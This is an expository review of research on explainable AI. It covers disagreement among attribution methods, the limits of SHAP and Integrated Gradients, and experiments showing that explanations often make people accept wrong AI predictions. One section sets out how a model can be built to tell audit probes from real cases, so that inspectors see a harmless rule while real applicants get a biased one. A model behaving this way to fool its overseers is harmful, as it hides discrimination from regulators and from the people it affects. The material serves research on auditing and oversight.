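Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The data scientists minded when the methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the output. Few minded differences in the numbers themselves, since the methods use different scales.

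The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on two tables of data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, and severe for news articles. For photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

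Some of this disagreement doesn't mean that any method has made a mistake, as the bank's regression shows:

- The plain gradient gives the formula's weights: 0.04 for debt, 0.8 for late payments and −0.1 for years in the job. Late payments come first.
- Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's own value gives 2.0, 0.8 and −0.2. Debt comes first.
- Shapley values, measured from the average applicant, are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Debt comes first again, but her two years in the job now raise her estimate instead of lowering it.

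All three sets of numbers are correct. Having two years in the job lowers her log-odds compared with having none, and raises them compared with having six. The same distinction may explain why Krishna and colleagues found two pairs of methods that agreed well within each pair but disagreed strongly across pairs. One pair was plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a case. The other was gradients multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients.

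Practitioners usually resolved disagreements without working out which question each method answered. In a second study, 25 researchers and data scientists saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose SHAP 66.7 per cent of the times it was offered, and gradients multiplied by the input 7.0 per cent of the times that was offered. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. The second reason is worrying because people who pick the explanation they already believe will rarely learn that the model works differently.

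*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more about it. That would somewhat reduce confusion for the bank, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is faithful, since both may be wrong in the same way.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

Suppose the applicant wants to know whether her estimate would fall if she paid off a little of her debt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably answer questions of this kind. The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average reference output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's contribution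 depends only on its own function.

The theorem makes two further assumptions:

1. The input can vary within a range around the applicant's value, and some of the reference data lie outside the range that the question is about.
2. The kind of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question within that range, and to follow a line with bends in it elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

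Under these assumptions, for any rule that turns the scores into an answer:

guaranteed detection rate ≤ worst-case false-alarm rate

The detection rate is how often the user correctly concludes that, say, more debt lowers the estimate, and the false-alarm rate is how often she concludes this when it is untrue. She does no better than random guessing on these measures.

The proof uses two models that get the same score but behave in opposite ways. In a simple version, the only input is the debt ratio, and the reference is a ratio of 30 per cent. Model A's estimate rises steadily from 12 per cent at a ratio of 30 to 40 per cent at a ratio of 50. Model B's rises from 12 per cent to 45 per cent at a ratio of 45, then falls by one point for each further point of the ratio, so it is also 40 per cent at a ratio of 50. Any complete method must therefore give the applicant's ratio of 50 a score of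 28 points under both models. If she cuts her ratio to 48, her estimate falls to about 37 per cent under model A but rises to 42 per cent under model B.

Both rates in the theorem are worst cases over all the models that the assumptions allow. The theorem doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about any particular model, and it doesn't apply to the bank's regression, which is linear in the log-odds. An officer who knows the reference can work out the effect of each extra year in that regression. The applicant's job contributes 0.4 to her log-odds because she has four fewer years than average, so each extra year must lower them by 0.1. The positive score therefore doesn't mean that more years would raise the estimate.

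Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem occurs with ordinary models by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether changing the input would have much effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

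SHAP was only meant to divide up a gap, but people also use it for the question the researchers tested, which it doesn't answer. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on the relevant inputs. The bank's staff, for example, can enter a debt ratio of 48 per cent and read off the new estimate. Testing requires many more runs when many inputs vary together. In one of the paper's examples, checking whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs, even assuming that the model's output can change only at a limited rate. The test then detects over 90 per cent of models that react, with no false alarms.

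*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives some support to the concern about direction. It compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features. The scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects, but almost not at all with their direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, at 0.41. Language models are very different from credit models, so the figures themselves may not carry over.

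*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds another limit, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together. In the fraud check described earlier, the officer might learn more from a joint score for the new address and new phone number than from separate scores of ½ each.

### Hiding a biased model

So far nobody has been trying to deceive the user. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a lender could pass an inspection with a model that discriminates. The trick relies on the invented cases that both methods feed to the model. One of LIME's invented applicants might have 0.6 late payments, which no real applicant has. The lender trains a second model to recognise such cases and combines the two:

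output = biased rule, if the case looks real; harmless rule, if it looks invented

Real applicants get the biased decision, while LIME mostly describes the harmless rule. The researchers tested this with biased rules that used only race or gender and harmless rules that used a decoy, an input such as the size of loan repayments relative to income. The table gives the results with a single decoy on cases kept out of training.

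| Dataset | Hidden input | Lost first place in LIME | Lost first place in SHAP | Decisions matching the biased rule (version built to fool SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME matched the biased rule in every real case. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the harmless rule used two decoys. Race then dropped from the top rank in SHAP's explanations in only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of Communities and Crime cases.

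The attack works only if the lender can tell invented cases from real ones fairly accurately, and a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. More importantly, the bias still affects decisions about real people, so an inspector who compared men's and women's approval rates would have caught the German Credit model without any explanation, though a real lender would probably discriminate less crudely. Researchers are still working on defences, such as the one that *SHLIME* (2025) proposes. Until one is well tested, a regulator shouldn't accept a clean LIME or SHAP report from a lender as proof that its model is fair.

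### Finding a faulty model by inspection

Most faults in models are accidental, and the inspector doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults to see whether explanations reveal them. In one experiment they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. The network learned to use the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched more than 85 per cent of them to the answer linked to that cue, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10 per cent.

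The researchers scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. On tagged X-rays of hands, plain gradient maps from the faulty network scored 0.65, so an inspector who already suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. But maps from the sound network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56. On photographs of dogs, the sound network's maps scored 0.76, higher than the faulty network's 0.71. A bright patch over a tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed that a network was using blur.

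An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. The researchers compared the two networks' maps for such pictures and concluded that the maps would not alert her. Their figures are less clear-cut. On the hand X-rays, the two networks' maps had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which the paper's own scale counts as weak, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this kind of comparison and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults. But an inspector usually has no sound copy of the network to compare it with.

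The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
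|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, so people became unsure but didn't reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names. TCAV helps only if someone thinks of the right concept to test.

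The study covered only image models, and a suspicious input may be easier to spot in a table with four named columns. A bank can test whether its staff would spot one. It could train copies of its model on altered records in which loans with one branch's code nearly always default, then give staff the explanations without telling them what is wrong. It should also include copies without the fault, to count false alarms.

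## Do explanations help people notice wrong predictions?

A loan officer usually has to decide whether to accept a model's prediction for one applicant, rather than judge the model as a whole. Researchers have run many experiments on decisions of this kind. So far, explanations have mostly failed to help people notice wrong predictions, and in several experiments they made people more likely to accept those predictions.

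### How the experiments work

Researchers choose cases whose true outcomes they know, so they can mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong. They randomly assign participants to see each case with either the model's answer alone or the answer and an explanation. They then count how often people in each group accept right answers and wrong ones. Explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they widen the gap between those two rates.

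Average accuracy can rise even if the gap stays the same. In the bank's test of its officers, explanations raised acceptance by ten percentage points for right and wrong recommendations alike (from 70 and 60 per cent), and good decisions increased only because the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same change in behaviour would have brought no gain, or a loss:

| Cases in which the model is right | Good decisions without explanations | Good decisions with explanations |
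|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 64 | 70 |
| 50 of 100 | 55 | 55 |
| 30 of 100 | 49 | 45 |

If a is the share of cases in which the model is right, and explanations raise both acceptance rates by d, then

change in accuracy = a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

If the model is right in exactly half the cases (a = 1/2), a general rise in agreement doesn't change people's accuracy, so any change in accuracy means that they have become better or worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This holds only for decisions with two options. On a question with four possible answers, someone can reject the model's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

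In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 179 people four loan applications, two of which a model had predicted correctly and two incorrectly. Participants decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation. The style of explanation and the model's claimed accuracy (96 per cent for some participants and 63 per cent for others) both had a significant effect on their decisions. However, no group reconsidered without an explanation, so if people decided better the second time, it might have been simply because they had thought about the case twice.

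### Why the comparison must be with the prediction alone

Studies that compare explained predictions with no help can make explanations look more useful than they are, because the predictions alone may account for the benefit. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw its predictions, and people who saw both predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations brought no specific further improvement.

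*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulates earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. People given explanations did not outperform the model alone in any of them. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent of the time when they had a model's predictions and explanations. The model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so participants would have done better by copying all of its answers.

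In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues used a stricter comparison by showing the group without explanations the model's confidence as well as its answer. Most models can produce a confidence score with little extra computation, and a low score already gives the user a reason to be careful. An explanation is worth the effort of reading only if it adds something to that score.

### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

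*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model are better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, all online workers. The model was a linear regression that predicted apartment prices from either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw its weights, others saw only its predictions, and one group had no model. For each apartment, participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, then gave their own estimate. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour came from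 how the model was presented.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but this did not make them use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the eight-input black box, although the model was more accurate than they were. They reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so anyone relying on an attitude survey alone would have wrongly concluded that they followed it more closely.

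The last two apartments tested whether people could correct a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who saw the weights had the information they needed to notice this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants with the black box did (p = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand). The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights also estimated its price less accurately than those with the black box, and participants with no model did better than either group.

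A second experiment, with 750 new participants and apartment prices a tenth as high, gave similar results. The researchers suspected that a screen full of weights distracted people from the apartment itself, and later experiments support this. When people priced all the apartments before seeing the model, those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. So participants could recognise the problem, but they needed something besides the weights to draw their attention to it.

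These participants saw the model's real formula, but most users of a complicated model receive a post hoc explanation, which may be partly wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such errors affect understanding. The researchers told 200 people with university degrees that an AI sorted jagged curves into two classes. The class depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a dip, and a heat map highlighted that stretch without showing which it contained. For some participants, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it overlapped the true stretch by only 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

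| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

People did little better than guessing when overlap was 70 per cent or lower, so faithfulness mattered for this task, but it was far from sufficient. Even with perfect heat maps, some participants scored highly while others stayed close to 50 per cent, and only 14 of 51 could say afterwards that the AI looked for peaks and dips. Another 31 named a wrong pattern, though some of them had predicted the AI's answers accurately. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heat maps were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation helped them will not reveal a bad one.

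The curves were deliberately meaningless, so participants couldn't use what they already knew. A loan officer knows what debt is and might get more from an imperfect explanation. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured whether people could predict a model, not whether they could correct one. The apartment experiments give reason not to assume that people who can predict a model can also correct it.

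### What happens when the model is wrong

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. They selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the test questions), which left room for each to correct the other. On the reviews, they also paid a bonus for scores above 90 per cent, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

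People judging beer reviews alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 89 per cent among those shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent among those also shown highlighted words. Each group had about 100 people. The published figures imply a 95 per cent interval for the effect of highlighting from about 2.5 points worse to about half a point better, so a worthwhile gain is unlikely on this task. The researchers found no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

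On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, a difference hidden by the averages. On book reviews, however, the explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people easily saw most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less, though they could not rule out other causes.

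The test questions also show how a good explanation can do harm. No program at the time could write sensible explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, in the style of a test-preparation book. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for that answer. Language models can now write such arguments for almost any answer, and researchers have since studied these machine-written arguments in separate experiments.

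In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested explanations under more favourable conditions. They asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score. Three scores were accurate, as judged by six graduate students in occupational psychology, and the other three were 40 points too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as the final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

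The charts for the wrong scores contained visible mistakes. One showed an applicant's final grade as a strong negative, but the CV gave an above-average grade. Participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants without them (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected them to compare the charts with the CVs and realise that the scores were wrong. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no significant difference. Participants with charts also felt that they understood the algorithm better, rating their understanding at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for those without.

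The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and moving away from a wrong score (−1 would be a perfect negative relationship). People in both groups did notice that something was off, moving an average of about 27 points away from the wrong scores and only 15 points away from the accurate ones. The comparison was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had planned a different test and looked at this one after seeing the data. The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, although it agrees with the results for beer reviews and test questions.

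In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Just over half also saw SHAP values for the AI's answer. The researchers tampered with the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the AI did slightly more harm than good.

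The paper concludes that explanations can increase this harm. People who received them found the AI more transparent, and people who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with either attitude also tended to give up more right answers. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the attitudes may not have caused people to give up those answers. Someone who tends to defer to computers might rate the AI highly on all these measures and also change more answers, whether or not she sees an explanation.

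The direct comparison between the two groups avoids this problem but is inconclusive. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105. With 200 people, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.24, so the explanations may have had no effect. The correlation with correcting wrong answers was 0.039. The experiment doesn't show that explanations increased overreliance, though Matschak and colleagues give a plausible account of why they might.

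### What the meta-analyses pooled

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) averaged more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39), or 2.3 points if individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 points.

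People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. At the bank, the model is more accurate than the officers. They make 64 or 70 good decisions, and the bank would get 80 by always following the model.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to update this work with very little human involvement. The agents find new experiments, extract their results and recalculate the average. In October 2026 the estimated loss was 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap a great deal, so the larger figure is not good evidence that combinations have become worse. Someone should probably check a sample of the extracted numbers by hand.

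Neither average isolates the effect of explanations, because neither compares explained predictions with predictions alone. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues made that comparison. People with explained predictions performed better than people with no AI, but no better than people who saw only the predictions. The three-group experiment of 2020 showed the same pattern.

Explanations can change people's behaviour even when their average effect on accuracy is zero. Suppose three banks run the test described earlier, with models that are right in 80, 50 and 30 of 100 cases. Explanations change the number of good decisions by +6, 0 and −4, an average gain of less than one. A meta-analysis might report no effect, although the officers at all three banks accepted ten percentage points more of the wrong recommendations. It might also report no effect after combining the results for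 beer and book reviews, where explanations had opposite effects when the AI was wrong. Meta-analyses could avoid the first problem by pooling the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, but only if every experiment published both.

### Are the experiments a fair test?

Many of the participants were online workers who earned a few dollars for an unfamiliar task. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results of Bansal and colleagues, because on all three tasks their participants did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone. Experts might still use explanations better. In the job applicant study, 88 participants had experience of selecting staff. Their experience made no significant difference, but a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment on identifying birds in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts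 more than experts.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure with help from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Heat maps showing what the models had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, so medical training was evidently not enough to make the heat maps useful as a warning.

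The poor results are harder to blame on weak explanations. The apartment experiments used the model's own formula, which is as faithful as an explanation can be. Some of the heat maps for the jagged curves were perfect by design. On the beer and book reviews, Bansal and colleagues replaced the computer's highlighting with phrases one of them had picked by hand, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Most of these explanations gave reasons for the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Other designs, such as those that have people decide first or that also give reasons for the alternative, might work better.

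A more serious weakness is that the experiments use many people and few mistakes.

| Study | People | Wrong outputs that each person judged |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 | 2 large errors in 12 apartments |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | 1,118 recruited | 8 of 50 |
| Bansal and colleagues, test questions | 508 recruited | 7 of 20 |
| Chae and colleagues | 179 | 2 of 4 |
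| Hunsicker and colleagues | 218 | 3 of 6 |
| Matschak and colleagues | 200 | 6 of 12 |

Participants in the same study usually judge the same mistakes. Recruiting another thousand people would show more precisely how people respond to a model's mistake about an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, but not how they respond to other mistakes. The contrast between beer and book reviews suggests that the kind of mistake matters a lot. If so, a bank can't assume that its officers will respond to its model's mistakes the way participants responded to the ones in these studies.

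The artificial tasks could bias the results in either direction. Many of the planted errors were very large, and a real credit model's errors are often subtler, so officers might notice fewer of them than these participants did. But officers also have more time and better reasons to care, so they might notice more. The participants in the job applicant study spent an average of 13 minutes reading six CVs, rating the applicants and filling in several questionnaires, and many may never have compared the charts with the CVs.

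Officers can also find out things that the model wasn't given. When an explanation lists "two late payments", the officer can check whether they were the applicant's. In most of these experiments, participants had only the information on the screen, which in the apartment and review tasks was much the same as what the model had used. Those experiments therefore can't show whether explanations help an overseer decide which facts to check.

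## Do written explanations from language models work better?

A loan officer can read a language model's written explanation without the training needed to read a heat map or a list of SHAP values. In most experiments so far, such explanations have led people to accept more of an AI's answers, including wrong ones. Two small studies from 2026 found that people caught more errors with written explanations. In both, the text seems to have covered more than just the AI's chosen answer.

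### A second model often writes the text

Often one program makes the prediction and another writes the explanation. The bank could keep its regression and have a language model write a paragraph about each applicant for the loan officer. If the language model receives the application and the estimate but not the formula, its paragraph can only suggest what might justify the estimate. Given an estimate of 40 per cent, it might write that the applicant owes half her yearly income, has already paid late and has spent only two years in her job. Given an estimate of 12 per cent for the same application, it might write that she has paid late only once and has held a steady job for two years. Both paragraphs agree with her file, and the officer would probably find either reasonable.

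*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems in which a language model turns SHAP values into sentences. The resulting text is only as faithful to the predictive model as the SHAP values are, provided the language model reports them correctly. A language model can also make the prediction itself and then give reasons for it, but those reasons may not reflect how it made the prediction. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that language models do not always follow the reasoning they write out.

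Readers are poor judges of how well a written explanation reflects a model's reasoning. Palod and colleagues showed people answers to science problems from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked whether the accompanying text helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People who saw R1's own reasoning said it helped 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent for people who saw a justification written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3.

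### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares text with other explanations in detail. Its 623 participants, who had no medical training, looked at 12 photographs of skin and judged whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. An image model also gave an answer for each photograph and was right for 10 of the 12.

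The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of assistance. One group saw only the image model's answer and its confidence. Each of the other three groups also saw either a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4V had no part in the prediction, so its paragraph could not show how the image model reached its answer.

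Without help, participants were right 69.7 per cent of the time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's answer.

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With GPT-4V's paragraph | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

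Forms of assistance that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations mainly changed how often people agreed with the AI. The extra harm from the paragraph, compared with the answer alone, is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate it at 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

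GPT-4V rarely described signs that were absent from the photograph. In one case, the image model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. A lay reader could confirm this by looking, but would not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too. Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, people shown explanations rated as poor did better with text than with heat maps, so they seem to have followed the text regardless of its quality.

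These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and its lead author then put the gain at "about 13%" and the loss at "about 21%", according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI.

### When does the text pay off?

Compared with the answer alone, the paragraph adds 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and costs 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

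change in average accuracy = p × 4.8 − (1 − p) × 6.5

The change in average accuracy is zero when p, the share of cases where the AI is right, is 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58 per cent. Above that rate, the paragraph raises average accuracy, even though people also accept more wrong answers. In the experiment the AI was right 83.3 per cent of the time, so the gain is 2.9 percentage points. In 1,000 photographs, people would make about 40 more correct diagnoses where the AI was right and about 11 fewer where it was wrong.

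The break-even point shows only when the paragraph beats the bare answer, not when either beats having no AI. Lay people do better with the AI than without it only if it is right more than about 63 per cent of the time without the paragraph, or about 61 per cent with it. An AI that is right 60 per cent of the time would therefore make them less accurate either way, though the loss would be slightly smaller with the paragraph.

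The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy. In the experiment, most of the improvement from AI help came from harmless moles, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms. The paragraph may also mainly prevent false alarms, and the mistakes it adds may be missed melanomas. If so, at the experiment's level of accuracy, it would do more harm than good whenever a missed melanoma is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would surely put the ratio higher.

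Another developer also cannot assume that the 58 per cent figure will apply to their own system. People might follow an AI less after seeing it make many mistakes, which would change both the gain and the loss.

### Were the physicians really immune?

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each of 12 photographs instead of choosing between two options. A different image model was right in about 79 per cent of these cases. Without help, the physicians got the first diagnosis right 11.5 per cent of the time. Seeing the model's answer and confidence raised this by 25.8 percentage points, but the gain was only 17.7 points when they also saw GPT-4V's paragraph.

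*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best without any explanation. They did on average, but chance could easily account for the 8.1-point difference between no explanation and a written paragraph (p = 0.268). The 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the paragraph to 4.4 points better.

Wrong answers from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of assistance they had. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, arguing that physicians check an explanation against what they already know. That may be right, but the physicians' accuracy also had very little room to fall. Each of them saw about 2.5 cases that the AI got wrong. If they could have diagnosed 11.5 per cent of those unaided, the 153 physicians together would have got about 44 right, or 11 for each kind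 of assistance. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was an estimated 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). However, a student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and writes down another wrong one also counts as deferential. People who know less dermatology will therefore look more deferential even if they follow the AI no more often.

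Some specialists seem to benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7 per cent when they also had explanations. With explanations, 34 improved and 20 got worse. The averages don't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes.

### Does it matter who answers first?

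Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some made their own diagnosis first, then saw the output and could change their answer. The others saw the output from the start and later answered again with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same with either order, for both lay people (p = 0.650) and physicians (p = 0.572).

The order had more effect on the share of people who counted as deferential. When the AI came first, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people, although the increase was not significant after adjustment for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 percentage points, in the group that received GPT-4V's paragraph.

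The paper calls these results "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which seems too strong. The 153 physicians were split across four kinds of assistance and two orders, so each group had about 19 people, and 19 percentage points is three or four physicians. The deferential label also has the same flaw here as in the comparison with students. It is still plausible that seeing the AI's answer early anchors people, but this experiment is only weak evidence of that.

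### Medical students, income tables and start-up ideas

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off among 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student considered 15 real cases with advice from GPT-4, which was correct about 73 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

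Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points for the same number of students and decisions. The break-even point is 44 per cent with one pair of figures and 52 per cent with the other. *AI Transparency Paradox* also reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but its figures imply only 1.9. The effects have the same direction in both versions, so their direction is safer to rely on than their exact sizes.

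The students estimated how likely each diagnosis was before and after the advice, and the researchers used the change to infer how accurate the students were treating the AI as being. If a student thinks two diagnoses are equally likely, and an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time recommends one of them, she should then give that diagnosis a 73 per cent chance. With explanations, the students changed their estimates as if the AI's accuracy were 88.2 per cent when its advice was right and 79.2 per cent when it was wrong. They therefore gave wrong advice somewhat less weight than right advice, but still more than GPT-4's record justified. They also underestimated beforehand how much the explanations would sway them.

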